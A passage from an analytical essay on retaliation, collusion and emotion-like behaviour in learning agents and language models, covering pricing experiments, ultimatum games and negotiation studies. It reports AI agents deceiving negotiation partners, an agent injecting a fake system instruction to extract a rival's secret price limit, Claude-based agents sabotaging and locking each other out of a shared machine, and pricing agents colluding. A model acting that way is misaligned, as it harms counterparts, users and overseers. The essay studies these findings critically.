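| Both low | 40 | 39.2 |

The "punishment" comes from the middle row. After an undercut, the low price is worth 38 and the high price 35.2, so the agent that was undercut charges the low price. The high price is worth less because the other agent is about to charge the low price as well, and a shop that charges the high price against a low one earns only 1. The undercutter's table has the same row, so it also charges the low price during the punishment.

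An agent can learn these numbers without representing a threat. Suppose its entry for undercutting after a high-price day is 45, left over from when the other agent did not respond, and its other entries are already correct. Each undercut now moves the entry towards 39.2. With a learning rate of 0.15, the first update lowers it to 44.13, and the thirteenth lowers it below 40. After that, the agent undercuts only when it happens to try a price at random.

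Game theorists call this rule "win-stay, lose-shift", because an agent that follows it repeats its price after earning 4 or 5 and changes it after earning 1 or 2. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learning algorithms in its simplified market learned exactly this rule. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) also reports that Q-learning settled on a rule that punishes a deviation for a single period. But the outcome isn't guaranteed, because if both agents always charge the low price, neither gains by changing alone, and each earns a total of only 20.

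### The forced price cut

The best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), had two Q-learning agents sell competing products, each choosing among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain in a single round by changing its price alone, was about 1.47. The price that maximized their joint profit was about 1.92. Each agent saw only the two prices from the previous round, so there were 225 possible situations, and its table had 3,375 entries, one for each price in each situation. The agents could not communicate, whereas language-model agents may agree on prices in words.

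The researchers ran 1,000 sessions at each setting and usually stopped a session once neither agent's policy had changed for 100,000 rounds. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, the agents' profits ended up between 0.7 and 0.9.

High prices alone do not show that the agents retaliate, so Calvano and colleagues took pairs that had finished learning and forced one agent to cut its price for one round. The other agent cut its price in the next round, and the first agent cut again if its forced cut had been small. Both prices then climbed back, mostly within five to seven rounds. The other agent's price fell from 1.78 to about 1.54 on average, largely regardless of the size of the forced cut. The forced cut usually reduced the first agent's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent, and it was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

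The researchers had two further reasons to regard this as punishment. First, agents priced almost competitively if they could not observe past prices, and so could not respond to a cut, or if they gave little weight to the future. Second, after a small cut, both prices fell below the reduced price before recovering. Prices that were merely returning to their previous level should not first move further away from it.

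### Learned punishment or incomplete learning?

The high prices could also arise because the agents never learned how to profit from undercutting. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) recounts the terms that Calvano's team later adopted for the two cases. Collusion is "genuine" when rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and "spurious" when the algorithms have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable.

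den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, studied a version with only two prices, in which they could analyse the possible strategies completely. They found that many of the high prices did not come from strategies with a reward-and-punishment structure. They also showed that strategies without this structure can produce the same fall and recovery after a forced cut. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that the agents start a price war after a price rise as well. It's hard to see what a rival has done wrong by raising its price.

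The rule in the two-shop example has this quirk too. If both shops are charging the low price and one raises its price, the prices no longer match, so both charge the low price the next day. Yet neither shop can profit by deviating from the rule. So an indiscriminate response, though odd, is compatible with genuine punishment.

In the newest and most thorough audit, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of agents in a reconstruction of the original market and then switched learning off. The forced price cut had the same effect as before, and 98 percent of pairs returned to their earlier prices or price cycle. A forced price rise also made the other agent drop its price, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations eventually led to the same prices or the same cycle, so those agents would have returned after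 any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat this as their pivotal test, but it seems less decisive, because every situation in the two-shop example also leads back to high prices, and the threat there is real.

Their profit calculation is harder to answer. A single forced price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best long-term plan against each agent's fixed policy, taking its reactions into account. That plan earned 17.5 percent more on average than the agents were earning. Both agents were already doing as well as they could in only one of the 1,024 pairs. The reactions thus deter an agent from cutting once and then returning to its old policy, but they don't deter a better-planned deviation. In the two-shop example, by contrast, no plan of any length beats keeping the price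 high.

They attribute the missed opportunity to the decline in exploration. As the agents try fewer random prices, they encounter only a small set of situations. The entries for all other situations keep their starting values or are based on only a few tries, so the agents never try the profitable plan.

Another of their tests matched each agent with a scripted opponent that charged a high price until the agent undercut it, then charged a low price forever. Within four rounds, 77 percent of the agents had undercut it. This is weak evidence that they did not expect punishment, because they had never met such an opponent in training and were unlikely to know how to respond to one.

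The 2020 results do not fit easily with the new ones. Calvano and colleagues calculated that in about half of the sessions in their main experiment, both agents were responding optimally at the prices they reached. The average shortfall was 0.2 percent, and they concluded that a very clever opponent could gain little by exploiting the agents. From their reading of the procedure, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier figure covers only changes of one step at a time. When they trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the gain available from exploiting an agent fell to 10.4 percent. Longer training narrowed the gap, so part of the disagreement may be due to how long the agents learn, though five pairs are very few.

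Some researchers still assume that punishment sustains collusion. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) treats the learned policies as an implicit system of penalties and aims to prevent collusion by breaking up that system. Others have found that prices can rise without retaliation. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that this can happen when sellers repeatedly fit a faulty model of demand and set the best price under that model. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) attributes high prices to the commitment a firm makes when it lets an algorithm set its prices. A review, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), cites work in which Q-learning agents that explored enough did not collude, and adds that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

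On balance, the evidence suggests that these high prices last because of incomplete learning. The agents do respond to a price cut in a way that usually makes the cut a bad idea. "Retaliation" is a fair description of that response, but the response probably isn't what keeps prices high. This evidence comes from tabular agents in one simulated market, and nobody has yet run the full audit on agents with large neural networks.

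### How this differs from a grudge

A person with a grudge remembers an injury and holds it against whoever caused it, sometimes even when there is nothing left to gain. The agents retain much less. A pricing agent's only input is the last round's prices. Past undercuts have shaped the numbers in its table, but the table contains no record of any particular undercut. The racing drones respond only to current positions and speeds. In Gathering, an agent that returns after a hit chooses its next move from the image in front of it. Leibo and colleagues say that this type of learning is a leading theory of how animals form habits, and that their model therefore covers only behaviour that arises "by habit".

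Trained pricing agents do worse with new partners because the new partners' prices lead into parts of the table that the agents barely trained. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained agents new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the same with learning switched off and found an 80 percent loss of coordination on price. The agents can therefore seem to single out a particular opponent, but their input contains prices and no names. They would treat a stranger the same way as the old partner if it charged exactly the same prices. The particular pairing also accounted for much of the rivalry among the basketball teams that Kilduff and colleagues studied, but those teams knew whom they were playing.

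A pricing agent also does not direct its response at a particular competitor. Its price cut takes customers from every competitor at once, regardless of who was at fault. In the forced-cut experiments, the experimenters themselves had forced the initial cut. Unlike Jensen and colleagues' chimpanzees, these agents have no way to distinguish theft from other losses. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, found algorithms whose punishments did not depend on the rival's actions at all. High prices stayed stable because each algorithm in effect punished itself.

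Whether the response outlasts its usefulness depends mainly on whether the agent is still learning. Agents that kept learning after they got a new partner changed their policies and regained much of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the time the original learning took. If learning is turned off, the agent will respond to every price rise with a price war, however much money both sides lose. This behavior is as persistent and useless as some grudges, but it persists because the agent no longer updates its table.

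A table of the same size can hold a rule closer to a grudge. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote one by hand, using the agent's own last price to record whether a rival has undercut it. Once that happens, the agent keeps its price low permanently. Calvano and colleagues never saw their agents learn such a rule. They explain that while agents are still trying prices at random, one will sooner or later undercut the other by accident, and two agents following this rule would then be stuck at low prices until further accidents released them.

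## Agents that bargain, and anger as a tactic

Calvano and colleagues' pricing agents never learned to stay at a low price forever after a single undercut. People are often more willing to hold out at their own expense, even against a stranger they will never meet again. Economists study this with the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze first ran as an experiment in 1982. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything.

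*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) recounts the well-known finding that people turn down low offers, although a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount. In a single round between strangers, a refusal is good evidence that the responder cares how the two shares compare.

The envy coefficient $\alpha$ from the Fehr–Schmidt formula determines where refusals begin. Suppose the sum is 10 and the responder is offered $s$, which is less than 5. The proposer keeps $10 - s$, so the responder is behind by $10 - 2s$, and accepting is worth

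$$U = s - \alpha(10 - 2s)$$

Refusing leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0. The responder therefore refuses when $U$ is negative, which happens when

$$s < \frac{10\alpha}{1 + 2\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ the threshold is 2.5, so the responder turns down 2 and accepts 3. With $\alpha = 5$ it is about 4.5. The threshold never reaches 5, so a responder accepts an equal split no matter how envious it is.

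The linear form also gives a threshold of 2.5 if the weight on the proposer's payoff is $-1/3$, so we can't tell from refusals alone whether a responder dislikes being behind or wants to be ahead.

Anger seems to be a large part of why people refuse offers. *Outraged AI* (2025) describes a related game, in which an onlooker can punish a player who has divided money unfairly. Unfair splits make people angry, envious or disgusted, and these emotions motivate them to punish. Mozikov, Severin and colleagues (2024), in *EAI*, cite an experiment in which people made lower offers in the ultimatum game when they were disgusted with their opponent, but not when the disgust had an outside cause.

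Anger can enter a negotiation as an expression, a tactic, or a state that drives decisions. A tenant who writes to his landlord that the new rent is an insult is expressing anger. He may be calm and using the expression as a tactic because angry letters have worked before. Or he may be in a state that makes him refuse the new rent and move out at a loss, even if he never sends the letter. These often occur together in people, but in artificial agents they can have quite separate sources.

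### Anger and believable threats

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that an emotion can benefit people even though it makes them refuse offers at their own expense. Suppose a responder announces that she will refuse anything below 4. If she cares only about money, the proposer has no reason to believe her, because refusing an offer of 1 would cost her 1 and gain her nothing. But if he knows that a low offer will make her angry enough to refuse, he does better to offer 4, so she gets 4 instead of 1.

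This works only if anger is hard to fake. If calm people could imitate it perfectly, proposers would learn to ignore it. On Frank's account, showing anger is a useful tactic because it usually accompanies a real readiness to refuse.

Proposers in *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022) learned by trial and reward against a simulated responder, a mathematical model of human choice that included an emotional state. They learned to offer 60 percent to a responder in a negative state and 40 percent to one in a positive state. The responder did not have to look or sound angry, since a learning proposer can adjust to the refusals themselves.

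If its owner can commit it to refusing low offers, a program doesn't need anger to carry out that threat. One line of code can reject every offer below 4. But the proposer still has to find out about the rule and believe it. The owner could publish the code, though the proposer would have to trust that the program is actually running it, or the program could build a reputation over many rounds. A fixed rule also ignores context. It would reject an offer of 3 out of 6, even though an equal split would be unlikely to make a person angry.

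An agent that learns only from its own payoff will not learn to refuse low offers in one-off games. If it keeps a table of values like the pricing agents do, the value of accepting an offer of 1 settles at 1 and the value of refusing it settles at 0, so the agent accepts. To get refusals, a designer can add an envy term to the agent's reward, let it play repeatedly against proposers that adapt, or train it to imitate people who refuse.

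Chen and Wang (2019), in *Reaching Cooperation using Emerging Empathy and Counter-empathy*, took another approach and let the weight on the other player's payoff change with experience. The weight rises towards 1 when the two players' recent payoffs are similar and falls towards −1 when they differ. Chen and Wang call a positive weight empathy and a negative one counter-empathy, which they associate with envy and gloating. If the sum is 1 and the same split keeps recurring, their formula reduces to

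$$\lambda = 1 - 2\,|x - y|$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two shares. With 0.1 for the responder and 0.9 for the proposer, $\lambda$ is −0.6. The responder values that deal at $0.1 - 0.6 \times 0.9 = -0.44$, which is worse than nothing, so it should refuse. Offers become acceptable at about 0.19. Chen and Wang report that their agents could reach "absolute fairness" in the ultimatum game.

An unfair split lowers an internal number in this agent, $\lambda$, and the drop then makes the agent refuse, though the agent expresses nothing. This only partly resembles anger, because $\lambda$ falls by the same amount in the player who gets 90 percent.

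### Agents that learned to hold out

In *Deal or No Deal?*, an early study of agents that negotiate in words, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 typed negotiations between pairs of online workers. Each pair had to divide five to seven items, which were books, hats and balls. Each worker had private values for the items, adding up to 10 for the whole set. After ten turns, the pair could end without a deal, which was worth 0 to both.

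The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate these dialogues. It wrote fluently but compromised too easily. They then trained this agent to score points by negotiating against a frozen copy of the imitation network. After each dialogue, the training algorithm compared the agent's score with a running average of earlier scores, ignoring the partner's score. If the agent had scored above the average, the algorithm made all the words it had produced in that dialogue more likely, especially the later ones, and if it had scored below, less likely.

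This is self-play only in a loose sense, because the opponent never adapted. When the researchers updated both agents, the language drifted away from English, a detail that later got a lot of press attention. Even with the opponent frozen, they mixed in more training on imitating the human dialogues to keep the agent's language recognizable.

They also tried a form of look-ahead. Before each message, the agent generated ten candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the highest expected score. These are the results against people, who had been told that their partner was human:

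| Type of agent | Agent's score | Person's score | Dialogues with a deal | Agent's score in completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Trained for points | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Imitation with look-ahead | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Trained for points, with look-ahead | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

The agent with both improvements beat its human partners and got excellent terms when it closed a deal. But it closed so few deals that its overall average score was slightly lower than that of the agent that only imitated people. Its hard bargaining reduced the other side's average score by 1.6 points without raising its own.

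The agent's training partner explains this behavior better than spite does. Against that partner, a frozen network, the agent reached a deal 94.4 percent of the time and outscored the network 8.3 to 4.2. The agent tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, and the network usually gave in. People often preferred 0 points to giving in to an uncompromising opponent, much as responders do in the ultimatum game. Any refusals driven by anger in this experiment came from the people.

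The agents also learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to them. In one dialogue, the agent valued the two hats at 5 points each and placed no value on the four books or the ball. It opened by offering the ball in exchange for everything else. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats and gave up the rest. The agent scored 10 points and the person scored 6.

This result did not require rewarding deception itself. The agent lost nothing by conceding the books, but the other person saw the concession as a compromise. A high final score then reinforced everything the agent had written, including its opening demand for the books. With look-ahead, the agent could also choose that opening directly because the simulated conversations that followed it ended well.

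Lewis and colleagues describe this as learning to deceive, and they report numerous cases but don't count them. They point out that deceit requires hypotheses about another agent's beliefs, but the procedure only had to predict what the partner would write next, which it could do without representing those beliefs.

The agents sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. According to Lewis and colleagues, this probably happened because such words usually came near the end of the human dialogues and rarely led to more haggling, so the agents' simulations predicted that an offer beginning this way would be accepted. An agent could learn to use angry phrases as a tactic in the same way, if people in its training data tended to give in after reading them.

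Negotiating agents have since become much better. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2026) found that OpenAI's language model GPT-5 matched or outperformed business students who had taken a semester of negotiation training. Agents can also bargain aggressively without learning from human text. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu et al., 2026) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents, which use explicit probabilities to choose their offers. The Bayesian agents made aggressive proposals that the other players frequently rejected, but they still gained the most.

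### How language models respond to unfair offers

According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, several studies have found that language models often refuse low offers in the ultimatum game, although the models stop refusing when the prompt tells them to act as purely rational maximizers. How closely their behavior matches people's varies with the model and the wording of the prompt.

An instruction to maximize probably wouldn't switch off a state like anger so easily. A simpler explanation is that the models reproduce what people typically do in this famous game, which their training text must describe many times. The instruction may also clarify the task, since without it a model may reasonably treat fairness as the goal.

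The motive attributed to a model can also come from the experiment's wording. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) had models label each proposal from a menu that included "Propose very greedily" and "Propose generously", so a model that reported a greedy proposal was using the experimenters' word.

*Outraged AI* tries to measure something closer to a state that drives the decision. It made language models onlookers who could punish an unfair split in a single anonymous round. Participants rated how pleasant and intense their feeling was, from −100 to +100, after seeing the split and again after deciding. The numerical scale was meant to reduce the influence of emotional words and of phrases memorized from training text. According to the paper's subtitle, the models "prioritise emotion over cost".

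The paper rightly distinguishes between simulating emotional language and using emotion-like states to make decisions. It also notes that an earlier study of 100 language-model agents found a correlation between reported emotion and punishment but didn't show that the emotion caused the punishment. Ratings alone can't show this, because the same model produces both the rating and the decision. Once it has written −80, that rating is part of the text from which it generates its choice, and a decision not to punish would seem inconsistent with it. The rating could therefore influence the decision even if the model had no emotion-like state before writing the rating.

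### Telling a model that it is angry

Another approach is to assign the emotion in the prompt. Mozikov and colleagues told each model before the game that it felt anger, sadness, happiness, disgust or fear. One version of the prompt gave no cause for the emotion, another said the other player had caused it, and a third attributed it to something outside the game. They tested about ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and LLaMA 2, and compared how the emotions changed the models' offers and acceptances with how the same emotions change people's.

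Emotion prompts changed the models' decisions, but often not in the way emotions change people's decisions. Cooperation sometimes fell even when the assigned emotion was positive. GPT-3.5 followed the human pattern fairly well when prompted in English and poorly in Russian, while GigaChat, a model trained mainly on Russian, did much better in Russian. This suggests the effect depends on what a model has learned about how angry or happy people write and act in a given language. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

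In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for the sequence of emotions that gets a buyer the best price. They used 20 haggling scenarios, with items priced from $50 to $5,000, and three models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1) in all nine combinations of buyer and seller. Each turn, the buyer's prompt included a line such as "You feel [angry]". The sellers got no emotional instructions.

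A buyer's policy was a table of probabilities for moving from one emotion to the next, among six emotions and a neutral state. The researchers generated a population of policies, had each one negotiate, kept the most successful, and recombined and randomly altered the rest. A policy earned nothing if the negotiation failed, and otherwise an amount proportional to

$$\frac{b}{1 + \log e}$$

where $b$ is the buyer's saving as a share of the most it could have saved and $e$ is the number of rounds. With natural logarithms, a $b$ of 0.4 after six rounds earns about the same as 0.3 after three.

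Buyers who stayed angry or disgusted throughout often got better prices than buyers with no assigned emotion. GPT-5-mini sellers responded especially to anger and disgust, and DeepSeek sellers to sadness and fear, while Gemini sellers mostly held firm. But negotiations with negative emotions broke down more often. Evolved policies got better prices and had fewer breakdowns. In one series of tests, the average saving rose from 11.4 percent after one generation to 41.7 percent after five, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 90 to 100 percent.

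The model writes an angry message because it is prompted to feel angry, and a search procedure compares scores to determine when anger is worth expressing. The gains may be specific to these sellers, because Long and colleagues evolved and tested the policies against the same ones.

It is less clear whether the prompt also creates a state that makes the buyer refuse offers. "You feel angry" might make the buyer less willing to accept a price, or it might change only the buyer's wording and lead the seller to end the talks. Either effect would make more negotiations break down. An experimenter could separate the two by letting the "angry" model write the messages while a program with a fixed price limit decides when to accept.

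The sellers also used manipulative tactics, such as threatening to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds. Long and colleagues report that the sellers learned these tactics through the optimization, but only the buyers' policies evolved, so the sellers did not learn from whether the tactics worked. They were ordinary language models that had the tactics from the start, most likely from human text about selling.

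In *B3Emo* (Stepin, Mozikov and colleagues, 2026), ten models played games with emotions that were hidden from the other player, openly visible, or used to manipulate. In Kuhn poker, a very simple form of poker, the manipulative agents consistently did best because their ambiguous emotional signals concealed their cards. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with more uncertainty, emotional reasoning often made the models play worse. An emotional display can therefore be useful because it doesn't match the agent's situation. If such displays became common, Frank's argument implies that opponents should learn to ignore them.

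### Warmth and dominance in a tournament

In the largest test of bargaining styles, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025) invited people to write instructions for a negotiating agent. The first version of the paper covers 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations, all run on the small model GPT-4o-mini. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the published version covers over 180,000 negotiations. Every agent negotiated with every other agent over a chair's price, a rental contract and a job offer. The rental and job negotiations covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

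Another model, GPT-4.5, read each set of instructions and scored it from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. The scores therefore measure what the prompt writers asked for. Nobody assigned warmth at random, so warm prompts may also have been better in other ways.

Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals and left a better impression on their counterparts. They also earned more points overall in the multi-issue negotiations. Among completed deals, however, they earned fewer points, while dominant agents earned more but created less joint value. Dominance had no significant effect on the chance of a deal.

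Averages over completed deals alone can be misleading. Suppose a tough agent closes only half of its negotiations, at 8 points each, while a warm agent closes the same ones at 8 and the other half at 4. The warm agent averages 6 points per deal against the tough agent's 8, but it also averages 6 per negotiation against the tough agent's 4. Some of the apparent disadvantage of warmth may come from such additional, less profitable deals. Lewis and colleagues' toughest agent likewise had excellent completed deals but a mediocre overall average.

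An agent with a selfish aim can be harsh or warm in style. According to MIT Sloan, an agent called "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, so it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all, and then to use everything it learned to get "every drop of value". It used warmth as a tactic for a selfish goal, as an agent can use anger, and it did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

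The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", sent its counterpart what looked like a system instruction to list its offers from opening to final, and promised not to see the answers. Its counterparts rated it among the worst agents in the tournament to deal with. The tactic also exposes a weakness in committing a program to refuse offers, because a language-model agent can be talked into revealing a secret limit in its prompt, and an opponent that knows the limit has no reason to offer more.

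In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, as cautioning that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating. In the tournament, every agent's instructions mentioned that it could walk away.

MIT Sloan's press release describes the agents that left as refusing to tolerate ruthless tactics. They may have responded to hostile language as people in their training text do, or they may never have received an offer worth taking. Replaying the negotiations with the same offers in polite language would help to distinguish these explanations. If the agents still walked away, the cause would be the ruthless agent's terms rather than its tone.

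## Language-model agents that act and talk like rivals

The agents in the bargaining tournament knew their counterpart had its own interests, and some had instructions to be ruthless. Conflict can also start when nobody has mentioned an opponent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that copies of the same language model sabotaged each other after receiving incompatible tasks. In other experiments, language models have belittled each other in debates, given up points to stay ahead and described themselves as envious. In simulated markets, however, they have mostly avoided conflict.

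### Three agents and one server

In each episode of the experiment, three agents built on the same Claude model worked on a shared machine. The experimenters told each agent to convert the same Python program into a different language, but did not tell the agents about each other. They ran 120 episodes per model and observed each one for four hours.

According to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agents built on each model it tested quickly assumed that the other agents were getting in their way on purpose. The agents then locked each other out of the shared machine, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own. Anthropic quotes some of the agents' reasoning but does not say how many agents wrote that the interference was deliberate.

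Some episodes ended by force, when one agent locked the others out. In others, all but one agent gave up, all three agreed on a truce, or the conflict never settled. With Mythos 5, one of the newer models, 98 percent of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled.

These figures describe only how the episodes ended. Agents built on the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, and in some episodes the winner later undid the lockout. A high rate of truces therefore doesn't mean the newer models were peaceful from the start.

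The agents that got out of the conflict recognized that the others were following conflicting instructions. They removed their malicious code, left apologies for the others and asked for a human to step in. One agent, built on Opus 4.8, wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly".

The belief that the others were hostile was false at first, because each agent was only doing its own task. But it could quickly become true once one agent sabotaged another on purpose. This makes it hard to tell how much of the fighting came from the original mistake. The more charitable belief may not have caused the conflicts to end, since agents already inclined to stop may have been more likely to write it down.

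Each agent had a reason to sabotage the others even if it had no wish to beat them, because it could not complete its task while they kept replacing its version of the program. One agent, built on Mythos Preview, considered locking out the other two and weighed the possible harm to "real colleagues" against leaving the shared machine unusable for everyone.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to compare their versions' performance and keep the best one. The agent writing in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. When Rust won, the other agents accepted the result, even though this meant abandoning what their users had asked for. An agent that cared mainly about winning would probably not have conceded so easily.

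### Agents that avoid price wars

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a pricing game. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private message channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list of offers.

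An agent that wanted the biggest possible lead would have had reason to break such an agreement, because a seller that undercuts the others takes their customers. The agents' goals better explain the contrast with the shared machine, where an agent could succeed only if the others failed. In the market, they could all earn more by not undercutting each other.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, examined what pricing agents write about price wars and whether that writing affects their prices. They put pairs of language-model agents in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. Each agent had instructions to maximize long-run profit. In every round it received a record of up to 100 earlier rounds and the plan it had written the round before, then wrote a new plan and set a price. The agents could not exchange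 messages, and their instructions did not mention retaliation or price wars.

Prices settled above the competitive level, and small differences in the agents' instructions affected how far above. Agents whose instructions repeated the importance of profit charged more than agents whose instructions pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

Nearly every mention of a price war in the plans was about avoiding one. One plan included the advice to "avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war". But such worries appeared in only 221 of 88,419 sentences, about one in 400. They also might not have influenced the prices, since a model can write a plausible reason for a price it would have set anyway.

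Fish and colleagues tested this by resetting finished sessions to an early round, replacing an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and having the model set that round's price again. They did this with three such sentences in 42 sessions, for both agents and at 12 rounds, for a total of 3,024 cases. The new prices averaged 0.039 higher than the original ones, roughly 9 percent of the distance between the competitive price and the price that maximizes joint profit. When they instead inserted plans to undercut the competitor, prices fell by 0.038.

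So a written worry about price wars changes the prices an agent sets. The test was imperfect because the researchers also deleted the agent's notes about what it had learned and did not try a neutral sentence for comparison. But they deleted the notes in both versions, so the deletion can't explain why prices rose in one and fell in the other.

The same method could help test whether the emotion ratings in *Outraged AI* influenced the decisions that followed them. An experimenter could replace a model's rating of −80 with +80 and see whether the model still punishes.

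The worry in these plans is about the agent's own profit. It makes the agent less likely to attack its competitor, and nothing in the experiment indicates that the agent feels afraid. The source of the worry is also unclear. Fish and colleagues note that nobody can yet reliably trace a model's output to particular documents in its training data. They suggest that future models might learn collusive pricing from published antitrust cases. Their implantation tests used GPT-4, now an old model, but they report that prices were also high with GPT-5.2.

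### Debating under a threat of removal

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4) work on a task over several rounds. In every round, each model made a proposal after reading everyone's earlier ones. In the competitive version, the prompt explicitly described the discussion as a zero-sum game with one winner, whose proposal an evaluator would adopt. It added: "The losing agent will receive no benefits and will be removed from the platform." The same prompt told each agent that its first priority was to complete the task.

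Another language model rated the answers for puffery (boasting about one's own proposal), aggressiveness, incendiary tone and sycophancy. The average of these ratings is the "over-competition" score. These are the results when the task was to write a research proposal on an open question:

| Rating | Ordinary debate | Contest with threat | Contest with threat and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puffery | 0.74 | 2.62 | 1.76 |
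| Aggressiveness | 0.06 | 1.59 | 0.18 |
| Incendiary tone | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Sycophancy | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Over-competition score | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |

Boasting accounts for about half of the increase in the over-competition score from 0.25 to 1.15, and aggressiveness for most of the rest. The proposals also became less accurate, with their factuality score falling from 0.28 to 0.10 on a scale of 0 to 1. On questions with a single correct answer, the over-competition score rose only from 0.07 to 0.19, perhaps because boasting is less useful when an answer is plainly right or wrong.

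The fair judge was another language model that scored each proposal for qualities such as detail and feasibility and pointed out its weaknesses. With the judge present, aggressiveness almost disappeared, even though the agents were still told that the loser would be removed. This fits better with agents trying to get their proposals adopted than with agents strongly driven to defeat each other, because the judge's comments indicated what a good proposal needed. However, the judge also halved accuracy on the questions with a single correct answer, from 0.20 to 0.10.

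The aggressiveness rating may also make the debates sound more hostile than they were. Its definition covers both personal insults and presenting an opponent's ideas as incomplete or inferior. Some of the latter is hard to avoid when agents argue for their own proposals and an evaluator will adopt only one.

Ma and colleagues call their prompt a "survival instinct" prompt, but they did not test a version that kept the contest without the threat of removal, so we can't tell whether the threat added anything. In one variation, the agents voted each other out, and the average of the four ratings on research questions was 0.59, about half the score with the threat alone. But the voting required agents to review each other's proposals, which may have had the same calming effect as the judge. The statements that accompanied the votes became more competitive over time, with the rating for an expressed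 ambition to win rising from 0.09 in the first round to 0.97 in the third.

After the debates, the researchers told each agent once that it had won and once that it had lost, regardless of the real result, and asked for its reaction. In the four-agent debates, agents told they had lost accepted their punishment at least 98 percent of the time. In ten-agent debates with a somewhat different questionnaire, the same four models accepted it at most 8 percent of the time, and usually accused another agent of having done worse. A model with a settled attitude towards losing probably wouldn't change its answers that much.

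### Envy in points and in words

One menu in *neuralFOMO*, a study of envy-like choices in eight language models, offers the options (5, 7), (4, 2), (1, −1) and (−3, −5). The first number is the model's own points and the second is its peer's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose (4, 2) every time, whichever model they faced. In the linear form, choosing (4, 2) over (5, 7) again requires a weight $w$ below −0.2.

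But the prompt presented the game as part of a study evaluating language models on a 100-point scale, so a model could easily conclude that the aim was to outscore its peer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained that a modest lead was "reasonable in a competitive evaluation". It also argued that (4, 2) lets both models gain points, but (5, 7) does too.

The paper's descriptions of the models are hard to reconcile with their choices. It calls Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 "rigid competitors" on this menu but calls Mistral-Small-3.2-24B cooperative, even though it reports that Mistral also consistently selected (4, 2). The labels seem to differ because the models justified the choice differently.

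One of the study's scores also runs in the opposite direction from its name. The "self-first" score is meant to measure how strongly a model prioritizes its own points. Its formula is

$$T_1 = \frac{x_{\max} - x}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

where $x$ is the number of points the model takes for itself, and $x_{\max}$ and $x_{\min}$ are the most and the fewest it could take. On this menu, a model that takes 5 points scores 0, one that takes 4 scores 1/8, and one that ends up with −3 scores 1. A high score therefore means that the model gave up more of its own points. The paper nevertheless interprets high scores as self-interest and reports that self-interest rises from the first menu to the third. By its own formula, what rose was the models' sacrifice.

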